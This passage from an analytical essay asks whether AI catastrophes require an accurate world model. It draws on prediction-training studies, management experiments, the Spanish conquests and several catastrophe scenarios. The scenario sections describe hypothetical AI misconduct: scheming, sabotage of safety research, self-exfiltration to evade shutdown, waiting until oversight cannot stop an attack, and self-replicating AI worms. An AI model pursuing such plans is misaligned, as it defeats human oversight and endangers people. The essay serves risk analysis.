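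The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, compared size and prediction training more directly. They trained language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones, using more than ten million records of interaction. Another AI model then scored their predictions out of 100 by comparing them with what the real environments had returned:

| Parameters | Without this training | With this training |
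|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| 397 billion | 54.7 | 58.7 |

The smaller model with the training outscored the larger one without it. The training also reduced the larger model's lead from 7 points to about 2, even though the larger model has 11 times as many parameters.

In another experiment, the final stage of training used only command lines, but scores also rose by 5 to 12 points for software repair, search and tool use. The Qwen Team interpret this as a sign of general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and format counts for a fifth of the score, so the model may partly have learned how to format its predictions.

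The team also gave command-line tasks to a 35-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on prediction, and checked the turns where the model predicted in its reasoning what would happen next. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the success rate on the tasks rose from 33% to 40%.

One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the server's routing would be enough, and it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting the routing. The model then added the address to the list of accepted recipients, which solved the problem.

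The two percentages cover only turns with a stated prediction, and the trained model may have made its predictions in different, possibly easier, situations. Even 78.3% accuracy is low for planning far ahead. If errors were independent, ten predictions in a row would all be right about 9% of the time, compared with 3% before training. An agent at a command line doesn't need to predict that far ahead, because it can check the result of each command.

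### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

These agents had learned about their environments in training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead tests whether an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

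By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Memorised routes are little use in an unfamiliar game, so these agents must have learned during play how each game responds to their actions. This is strong evidence that agents based on language models can form a working model of a new situation. The ability depends on the setup as well as the network, since changing the setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points.

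The scores are much weaker evidence of coherence over a large domain. A game has a limited set of rules and responds to each move, and an agent can win with a model that is right only about what affects winning. Winning also doesn't show that the agent would make the same predictions about a position if it had reached it by different moves. An agent running a company for a year would have to keep thousands of facts consistent, including many it hadn't checked for months.

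### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent models

Larger models don't become more consistent in every respect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions and tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers spread around their average. Suppose a van should stop at a customer's door. If it always stops two metres too far on, its bias is 2 and its variance is 0. If it stops two metres short half the time and two metres too far on the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. The average squared error is 4 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

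Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance, or inconsistency between attempts, made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions often involve longer reasoning, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning than usual were less consistent, though about equally accurate.

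Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Variance's share of the error also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Variance's share can rise even when answers become less erratic, if bias falls faster than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 2 and variance falls from 4 to 3, the total error halves, but variance's share rises from 40% to 60%.

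Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Random errors would be an obstacle to a long plan with irreversible steps. Averaging several answers reduced variance in their tests, but they point out that an agent usually can't do the same with actions, because it can't reset the world between attempts. The agent could still compare several lines of reasoning before each irreversible step.

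Whether an agent's errors vary is a separate question from whether its world model is coherent. The van with fragmented rules always concludes that it can't go east from E after arriving from B. Its errors don't vary, but no possible map fits its rules. A van with a perfect map and loose steering would miss turns at random, so its errors would vary even though its model was coherent. The taxi network that lost track of its position on a good map is closer to the van with loose steering.

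The two properties do overlap. In the multiple-choice tests, each attempt came with a different set of example questions. If those examples changed a model's answer, then its answer to the same question depended on the text before it, which coherence tests also check for.

### One coherence test across sizes and training stages

The prediction studies measured how accurate models' predictions were, mostly one step ahead, and Hägele and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts varied. The same coherence test still needs to be run on models of several sizes, and on each model after every stage of its training.

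A command line would suit such a test because researchers can check its exact state. An agent could create an empty file called "draft" and rename it "notes", or create "notes" directly. Both histories leave the same files, so a coherent model should predict the same results for any later command that lists, copies or deletes them. For the distinction test, another history would put the file in a different folder, and the model's predictions should then differ where the real results do.

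The researchers would repeat each prediction many times to measure how much the model's answers vary by chance. If predictions after two equivalent histories differed by more than that, the model would be treating one situation as two. The test should include long sequences of commands, because the random-walk taxi network's failures appeared only in longer continuations.

To separate the four causes, researchers would need to change one at a time. They would vary model size with the same data, then vary the data, and then apply prediction training and task reward separately to the same starting model. The Qwen Team's comparison does part of this, testing two sizes with and without prediction training, but it scored each prediction separately and didn't check whether predictions after equivalent histories agreed. Task reward would be the most important to test, because if it raised success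 without raising coherence, agents could complete longer and longer tasks while premise 2 remained true of them.

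## How people and organisations succeed with mistaken mental models

People can also get better at a task without understanding it any better. In one experiment, French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by adjusting the position of a weight on each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Every student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

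Across 14 chains, the wheels' average speed on each student's last attempt rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, which closed about 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. The researchers also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth 4.5 (guessing would have scored lower). So the students' mental models (psychologists' term for the world models in people's heads) had not become more accurate, but each student could keep the changes that had worked.

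In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where its centre of mass is. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel, much as the van never tried the unlocked gate.

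Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the experiment, pointed out in the Scientific American article *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students avoided settings that made the wheel worse in every respect, so some knowledge of the world narrowed their search before feedback guided it further. The wheel was also very easy to learn from, because each run gave an exact score in about half a minute and a bad setting did no harm.

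### Small corrections in government and business

Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling through"*, argued that officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one of them and adjust it when they see the results. He argued that nobody knows enough to use the textbook method, in which an official trying to control inflation would rank everything that matters, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and rate every possible policy against the whole list. Officials who make small changes need to predict only what those changes will do, and their mistakes are usually small enough to correct. They also do not need to foresee every consequence, because other agencies and interest groups will notice the ones they miss and object.

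*Incrementalism*, Bendor's 2015 review, finds that Lindblom's method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main elements are widely used in many applied fields. Practitioners often combine these elements with optimisation, which is part of the textbook method. The combination resembles receding-horizon control, which also optimises only a few steps at a time.

Business managers can be badly wrong about basic facts. Mezias and Starbuck (2003), in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, concluded that managers' perceptions are often very inaccurate, although few studies have measured them. In the results on Starbuck's slide *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, about 35% of executive MBA students were very accurate, with errors below 11%. Another 35% gave figures 75% to 100% too low, and 24% gave figures 200% to 4,800% too high. Job experience did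 not reduce the errors. At one very large company, 40% to 80% of people answered "I don't know."

Starbuck and Mezias (1996) warned in an earlier article, *Opening Pandora's box*, that some of the measured errors may come from the research methods rather than the managers. An error also matters only if a decision depends on it. Misremembering a sales figure does little harm if someone looks up the right one before the company sets its budget.

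Greater accuracy may even hurt performance. Sutcliffe and Weber (2003), in *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, found that companies whose top executives saw their market with moderate accuracy later did better than companies whose executives were highly accurate or highly inaccurate. This kind of survey can't show that accuracy caused the difference, and the most accurate executives may have worked in the most difficult markets. Confidence also seems to matter. *Managers' perceptual errors revisited* (2010) attributes part of inaccurate managers' success to how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Managers who overestimate their company's internal strengths and feel sure of their estimates are likely to choose more disruptive strategies. Someone who knows that an estimate is poor can check it or make a smaller change.

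### How delay turns correction into error

Frequent corrections can make things worse if results take time to appear. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) gives the example of a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. He is right about being hungry but forgets the meals already on their way.

Sterman studied this mistake with the beer distribution game, a business simulation developed at MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player fills orders from stock and orders more beer, which arrives several weeks later. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5, but only the retailer sees what they buy.

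A simplified run with a single shop shows the problem. Suppose the shop aims to have 12 cases in stock at the end of each week, and beer arrives three weeks after the shop orders it. One shopkeeper orders enough to replace the week's sales and bring the stock back to 12. Another also counts the two earlier orders that have not arrived yet, and tries to keep two weeks' sales on the way.

| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on its way | New order | Stock, counting beer on its way | New order |
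|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 13 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 14 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 16 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 17 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

Both shops run out in week 7, because nothing they order in week 5 can arrive before week 8. The shopkeeper who ignores the beer on its way sees the stock falling and orders extra every week to make up the same shortage. All the extra beer then arrives, the shopkeeper stops ordering for four weeks, and by week 17 the shop owes its customers four cases. The new order of 24 cases is larger than any in the first round, although customers have bought eight cases every week since week 5.

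The other shopkeeper orders 20 cases in week 5: 8 to replace the sales, 4 to restore the stock, and 8 to increase the beer on its way from 8 cases to 16. By week 8 the shop is back to normal. Both shopkeepers check their stock equally often, so the difference comes entirely from one fact in the second shopkeeper's model. The first shopkeeper could partly make up for not having that fact by correcting less than about 60% of the shortage each week. The swings would then die out instead of growing, but the shop would take longer to recover.

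In Sterman's experiment, the costs of 11 teams averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and no more information than the players. On average, the players ordered as if they were counting only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. They also tended to exaggerate demand as they passed orders up the chain, so factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week. One factory player who ignored the beer on its way raised orders from 4 to 50 when the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20. A factory player on another team, who counted all of it, faced an even larger surge from the distributor and slightly reduced it in their own orders.

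Afterwards, most players thought that customer demand had risen and then collapsed, and they blamed the customers for their losses. Some refused to believe the real demand figures. Many wanted better forecasts, but these would not have solved the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the probabilities of different levels of demand, and orders still swung much more than demand did because the players understood too little about the delayed effects of their own orders.

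In two experiments, Fu and Gonzalez found that players of the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. An agent with only one attempt at a plan would not get that practice.

A fairly small amount of accurate knowledge may be enough to succeed. Gary and Wood, in *Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity*, measured people's mental models of a simulated business and found that those with more accurate models used better decision rules and got better results. They needed accurate knowledge only of the key principles of the business environment, not of the whole environment. *Consequences of Misspecified Mental Models* uses computer simulations to show that whether simple models beat overly complex ones depends partly on whether the manager controls all the relevant choices. These results support a weaker version of premise 1, in which a long plan needs an accurate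 model of the few relationships that decide its outcome, and above all of any delayed effects.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The closest historical parallels to an AI takeover may be the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. In the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues from these cases and Afonso de Albuquerque's Portuguese conquests around the Indian Ocean that a small group with modest advantages in technology and strategy can take over a much larger society. The same cases are also evidence about how much the invaders had to know.

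Cortés and Pizarro knew very little at first. Neither spoke the local languages or had a reliable map of the interior. Cortés also badly misjudged Aztec politics. He held the ruler Moctezuma hostage, expecting to control the Aztec capital through him. In 1520, after one of Cortés's captains massacred people at a religious festival, its people rose up and soon had a new ruler, so Cortés could no longer use Moctezuma to control the city. Cortés lost hundreds of men as he fled.

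Other people supplied much of the knowledge Cortés lacked. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard, had learned Maya. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a Maya town had given to the Spaniards, spoke Maya and the Aztecs' language. With their help, Cortés learned which peoples resented Aztec rule. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, who fought him, then joined him, and sheltered his men after they fled the capital.

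Cortés was also lucky. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new ruler. More Spaniards kept arriving by ship, so his worst defeat did not end the campaign. When he returned to besiege the city in 1521, tens of thousands of indigenous allies made up most of his army.

Pizarro made two voyages down the coast, in 1524 and 1526, before he invaded Peru. He also knew how Cortés had seized a ruler. The same move worked better for Pizarro because the Inca Empire was just emerging from a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar. An epidemic may have helped start that war by killing the previous emperor.

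Historians such as Matthew Restall dispute that a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies had been at war with the Aztecs long before he came and understood the region far better than he did, so the winning side as a whole did not have a poor model of it. Much of the evidence also comes from the conquerors' own letters and memoirs. Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and needed the king's approval, which gave him a reason to exaggerate his foresight. Pizarro's victory did not complete the conquest of Peru. An Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cusco in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

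Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo could reply that winning allies is a strategic skill, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic comparable to the American ones. I think this reply is good but limited. The conquests are evidence that a planner can succeed without understanding a society if people who do understand it are willing to help and the planner survives the first serious mistake, but they are poor evidence that a planner can do so without that help.

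### Expeditions and maps that nobody remembers

Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have come back. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, led about 600 men into North America in 1539 and also took local rulers hostage. He found no empire to seize and died beside the Mississippi in 1542. He had learned his method in Peru without learning where it would work.

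If badly informed expeditions had a 3% chance of success, a hundred of them would produce about three conquests, and someone who had heard only of the conquests would think that ignorance did no harm. The famous cases prove that success with a poor model is possible, but they are little help in estimating how likely it is. Low odds can still be dangerous if there are many attempts. If each of 50 independent attempts had a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 78%. Attempted takeovers would probably not be independent, though, because defenders could learn from the early failures.

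A well-known story in management research suffers from the same kind of selection. Hungarian soldiers lost in the Alps during the First World War find a map, calm down, wait out a snowstorm and return safely to camp, where their lieutenant discovers that the map shows the Pyrenees. The organisational theorist Karl Weick presented the story as a real incident, and an executive who heard it concluded that any old map will do when you are lost. Gelman and Basbøll point out in *When do stories work?* (2014) that Weick's text is almost identical to a poem Miroslav Holub published in 1977, which Weick didn't credit. Weick disputed the charge of plagiarism (*Another day, another plagiarist*, 2012).

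Nobody has confirmed that the incident happened. *“Any old map will do” meets “God is in every leaf of every tree”* (Gelman, 2012) traces the story to a 1972 conference volume, where the map seems only to have given the soldiers the confidence to find their own way. Gelman and Basbøll also imagine soldiers who trust the same map and walk off a cliff, and others who are never seen again. People would rarely tell such stories in management seminars, and the last would have no witnesses to tell it.

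Hindsight can also distort the record in the opposite direction, by hiding cases where a wrong analysis led to a good result. People who know that a decision turned out well tend to assume that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Executives Perceptual Filters* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) criticises management writing for assuming that analyses of past events show how those events really happened. The wheel and beer experiments are better evidence than either kind of anecdote because they include people who did badly.

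### Shared common sense and divided knowledge

People's mistakes are usually errors within a broadly coherent picture of the world, so their success is weak evidence about what an agent with a fragmented picture could do. Even a manager whose sales estimates are wildly wrong knows that customers want the goods they have paid for, that nothing sells from an empty shelf and that a lorry can't be in two places at once. People have tested this common sense many times a day since childhood, and most of them share it. The taxi network that fails after one unexpected turn has a much more fragmented picture. Language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text, which narrows the difference, but researchers don't know how coherent the models' picture of the world is.

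Organisations also reduce how much any one person has to know. The people who answered "I don't know" at the very large company may have known whom to ask. Mezias and Starbuck recommend designing organisations that can tolerate misperceptions, and ordinary companies already do this to some extent by using accountants, inspectors and second signatures. The wheel experiment is a simple example of this, since the previous student's settings carried knowledge that no student could have explained.

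A group of AI agents could divide its knowledge in the same way, with each agent responsible for one part of a plan. But copies of one AI model share the same gaps, so they would be worse at catching each other's errors than a group of people with different training and experience. An AI system could instead rely on human specialists, as Cortés relied on Malintzin and the Tlaxcalans. It would then need a good enough model of those people to keep their help, and they could stop helping once they understood what their help was for.

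## Which AI catastrophes would need an accurate model of the world

The sceptical argument is about catastrophes that an AI system plans and carries out over a long period. Other catastrophes could come from thousands of small decisions, or from many systems breaking at once, and these would require much less knowledge of the world. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six kinds of AI catastrophe on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent causes it or several. It describes a sudden loss of control as caused by a single competent AI, and a gradual loss as caused unintentionally by many. The seven dimensions do not include how much the AI systems would have to know.

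### Five questions about a scenario

The earlier evidence about feedback, opponents and human planners suggests five questions to ask about any scenario:

- **How many of its steps are irreversible?** Feedback comes too late to correct these.
- **How quickly and clearly do errors show?** Some errors show late or look like successes.
- **Does anyone oppose it?** Opponents can look for situations that the agent's model gets wrong, as the attackers of KataGo did.
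- **How far does it leave familiar ground?** Habits learned in training are less reliable in situations that training didn't cover.
- **Who holds the overall plan?** It could be the AI, a person or nobody at all.

The answers affect one another. For example, opposition makes more steps irreversible, because people who catch a failed attempt may prevent a second one.

### How much retries help

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and an agent has a 90% chance of success each time it attempts one. Its chance of finishing depends heavily on what happens after a failure:

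| After a failed attempt | Chance of finishing the plan |
|---|---|
| The plan is over | 12% |
| The agent gets one free retry per step | 82% |
| The agent can retry without limit, but each failure has a 30% chance of ending the plan | 52% |

The first figure is 0.9²⁰. With one free retry at each step, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An agent with no retries would have to cut its error rate at each step from 10% to 1% to do as well.

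For the third row, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failure ends the plan. The agent gets through a step if it succeeds at once, or if it fails, survives the failure and gets through later. Its chance s of eventually getting through is therefore

s = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)s

which gives

s = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, s is about 0.968, and s²⁰ is about 52%.

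If the agent can retry some steps freely and for as long as it likes, only the steps it can't retry limit its chance of success. If each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of working, a plan with 17 retryable steps and three irreversible ones would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³). The number of irreversible steps therefore matters more than the length of the plan.

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent, but an agent with a wrong model would often make the same mistake on every retry. If half of its failures came from such mistakes, 5% of steps would be impossible for it, and even unlimited retries would give it only about a 36% chance of finishing all 20 steps (0.95²⁰).

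Shared errors can also help the agent. Suppose all 20 steps of a plan depend on the same belief, which has a 90% chance of being true. The steps all work if the belief is true and all fail if it is false, so the agent has a 90% chance of finishing the plan, with or without retries. Its success depends much more on that belief than on the general quality of its model, which could be wrong about almost everything else.

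### A sudden takeover by one system

The best-known detailed takeover story is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, Agent-4, an AI at the fictional company OpenBrain, secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government and gains control of a growing economy of robots. A later system that inherits Agent-5's goals kills almost everyone in 2030.

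The plan takes years, but many of its steps give quick feedback. Agent-5 can see how officials respond to its advice and adjust what it tells them. According to the scenario, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 also doesn't need to forecast politics years ahead, so the argument from unpredictability is weak here.

A few steps leave much less room for error. If Agent-5 turned out to have the wrong goals, Agent-4 might be unable to replace it. Nobody could undo the final attack or rehearse it in full. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the AI waits so long before attacking because it already has the situation under control and loses little by waiting. It therefore builds an economy that can run without people and attacks only when it is extremely confident. He adds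 that the team doesn't feel strongly about the exact delay.

An AI that waits has less to predict, because it can gather evidence and power before it commits itself. It would still need to know when it was ready, and a long period without resistance could mean either that people were unable to resist or that they had not yet seen a reason to.

Lifland gives similar reasons why Agent-4 doesn't escape from the company. Most advanced chips belong to the leading AI companies, so an escaped AI would have trouble keeping up with the AIs still inside them. The more it spread, the more likely people would be to notice and unite against it. By staying, Agent-4 keeps its computing power, receives constant feedback and faces little opposition.

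The scenario partly treats a fragmented mind as an obstacle. Agent-4 begins with a "sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics". Before the political stages of the plan, it works out how its own network functions and rebuilds it into a more coherent system, Agent-5. If AI systems can't repair themselves this way, the later steps are less plausible.

But Agent-4 does some of the most important work before this repair, and it nearly fails. Weaker AIs find evidence that it is sabotaging safety research, an employee leaks a memo about the evidence, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 did little to bring about this decision, and if two members had voted the other way, the company would have stopped using it. In the scenario's second ending, which branches off at this vote, people slow down and stay in control.

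AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a variant in which the AI faces stronger opposition. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and the government responds somewhat more competently. Agent-4 expects that people may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, assuming that the leading Chinese AI will cooperate. The American government shuts down the original, but the copy survives.

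This plan requires better predictions than staying quietly inside one company does, because Agent-4 has to anticipate the hackers, the Chinese AI and the governments that later agree to run it. The predictions come true because the story is written that way, so the story shows what such a plan would require but isn't evidence that an AI could predict this well. Comparing the original scenario with real events doesn't provide that evidence either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI progress has been running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but this measures how fast AI systems improve and doesn't test the takeover plan.

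A poor world model would make a successful takeover less likely, but it could make a failed attempt more likely, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people. In the scenario "AI 2027", Agent-5 considers an open coup in late 2027 and decides against it because people could probably still shut it down. An AI that overestimated its strength might attempt one anyway, because the threat of shutdown deters an AI only if it can foresee that it would lose.

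### A slow loss of human influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe with no takeover plan. He gives the example of someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. This person can build a good model of Bob and work out what would persuade him, or try many messages and keep the ones that work. The second method needs hardly any understanding of Bob, because a change in how he intends to vote is easy to measure.

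Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because the results would take years to appear and he might never know what the alternative would have been like. Christiano therefore expects machine learning to make society much better at pursuing what it can measure than at pursuing what people care about. For example, an automated police force might at first reduce complaints by preventing crime, and later by hiding its failures and pressuring people not to complain.

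*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives an account of why people might be unable to stop this. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies would depend less on workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The paper compares such governments to states funded by oil revenue.

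People who lost influence in one area would find it harder to defend their influence in others. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying against limits to automation. If people turned to the state for protection, they would be relying more on a state that had less need of them. All of this could happen without AI systems seeking power together, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

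The answers to the five questions are very different here than for a takeover. Nobody is carrying out a plan, and people could reverse most of the steps if they acted soon enough. Errors in what the systems measure are quickly noticeable, but the larger loss becomes apparent slowly or looks like prosperity. If the share of important decisions made by people fell by 3% each year, it would drop to about 40% of its original level after 30 years, though no single year's decline would have seemed decisive.

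This scenario therefore doesn't require a global model, and a fragmented model could make it somewhat more likely. A system that has learned only which actions reduce complaints cannot detect that crime is rising. But a better model would not be enough to prevent the problem, because a system rewarded for reducing complaints might only use its better understanding of society to suppress them.

The systems still have to be good enough for companies and governments to want them, and if AI keeps failing at open-ended work, these organisations have less reason to hand over important decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. This criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would run smoothly to its end, but it doesn't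 mean that disempowerment would require an accurate global model.

### A sudden breakdown of many automated systems

The second part of Christiano's essay ends with a sudden catastrophe. By then, society relies on automated systems in its companies, police forces and armies. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few of these systems in situations unlike their training, and they fail. Their failures create more unfamiliar situations, so other systems fail too. People who are frightened or have lost their usual guidance make matters worse.

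This is the clearest case of a fragmented model making a catastrophe more likely. A country could use automated systems for years without problems and discover their shared weakness only in an emergency, just as the shortest-path taxi network performed well until there was a detour.

Systems that share a weakness are much more likely to all fail together. Suppose a country depends on ten automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given emergency. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰ if the failures are independent, but 1% if all ten are copies of the same AI model and fail because of the same weakness.

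Chin describes a much milder precedent, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A single large sell order, followed by sales from high-frequency trading programs, helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. None of the programs had to plan a crash or predict one. The quick rebound also shows that a failure isn't catastrophic just because it is fast. If automated power stations, hospitals and food suppliers failed together, people could not restore what they had lost within half an hour.

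Christiano's own version includes systems with good world models. He suggests that training may produce AIs that seek influence and behave well as long as this is useful to them. These AIs would stop cooperating in a crisis too severe for people to recover from, and would try to control what came afterwards. They would need to recognise the right moment, which makes their part of the scenario more like a takeover. The surrounding chain of failures could happen without any such AIs.

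Practicing for emergencies would help with failures that come from unfamiliar situations. But Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to spend much on preventing a large one.

### Software that spreads by itself

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated virtual network. The individual agents were unreliable at breaking into machines, but there were many of them, none was essential to the others, and they could keep trying difficult targets until an attack worked.

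The worm is close to the case in the retry calculation where retrying has almost no downside. One copy's failure barely affects the others, unless it alerts defenders who can protect every machine at once. Each attempt also has a quick, clear result, since a copy either starts running on the new machine or doesn't.

Such a worm keeps spreading if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. If every copy tries 100 machines and succeeds on 2% of them, it makes two new copies on average, and one copy becomes about 1,000 after ten rounds. If defenders reduce the success rate to 0.5%, each copy makes only half a new copy on average, and the outbreak soon dies out. An AI that fails 98 times out of 100 can therefore be a serious problem, but a moderate improvement in defence can be enough to stop it.

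*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing self-replicating agents and agents copying themselves on their own initiative. Either way, there would be no single off switch once the agents had spread. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic researchers that even small models could copy themselves onto televisions and household appliances.

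A fragmented model would do little to prevent this kind of spread, because each copy needs to understand only the machine it is dealing with. The gaps in the model could make the damage less predictable, since a copy might disable a machine without recognising that a hospital relied on it. But because every copy has the same gaps, one defence might stop them all. An agent with a broader understanding would be more likely to find a way around that defence.

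A worm could also spread widely and disrupt power supplies or communications without taking control or having any larger purpose. To turn access to millions of machines into lasting power over people, its copies would have to coordinate and respond to governments, which would require abilities much closer to those needed for a takeover.

### Misuse by people who supply the plan

A person who misuses an AI can choose the goal, divide the work and decide when to act, so the AI may only have to help with the parts the person can't do alone. Chin describes AI's role in biological attacks as making certain steps of an existing path to harm easier or more accessible.

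The historical example in Chin's paper is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people. Investigators concluded that the attacker had specialised knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. An AI that supplied some of that knowledge could make a similar crime possible for more people, even if it could not predict how governments would react. When Chin wrote in 2025, researchers still disagreed about how much language models alone would help.

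When someone misuses an AI, the plan may need an accurate model of the world, but a person can supply most of it, as people already do in ordinary crimes and wars. The AI needs to be accurate only about the part it is helping with. The sceptical argument doesn't distinguish between what the plan requires and what the AI requires. The AI's mistakes in its part still matter, because an attacker who lacks expertise may not notice bad advice until it is too late to correct.

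A fragmented model of the world could also make misuse easier. To refuse harmful work, an AI has to recognise what the work is for. A system that considers each request separately may refuse a harmful project as a whole but help with a part of it.

### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Irreversible steps | How errors show | Opposition | Unfamiliar ground | Who holds the plan | AI's need for an accurate global model | Effect of a fragmented model |
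|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Few but decisive | Quickly at first, too late at the end | Strong once people notice | A lot by the end | The AI | High at a few points | Success less likely, failed attempts more likely |
| Slow loss of influence | Hard to identify | Quickly in measured results, slowly elsewhere | Scattered and weakening | A little at a time | Nobody | Low | Somewhat more likely |
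| Sudden breakdown | None that anyone plans | Too quickly for people to respond | Not necessary | A lot, all at once | Nobody | None | Much more likely |
| Self-spreading software | Few | Quickly after each attempt | Strong | Little | Nobody, or whoever releases it | Low | Little effect on spread, but easier to block |
| Misuse | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Police and security services | Depends on the attack | A person | Low | Worse help, but fewer refusals |

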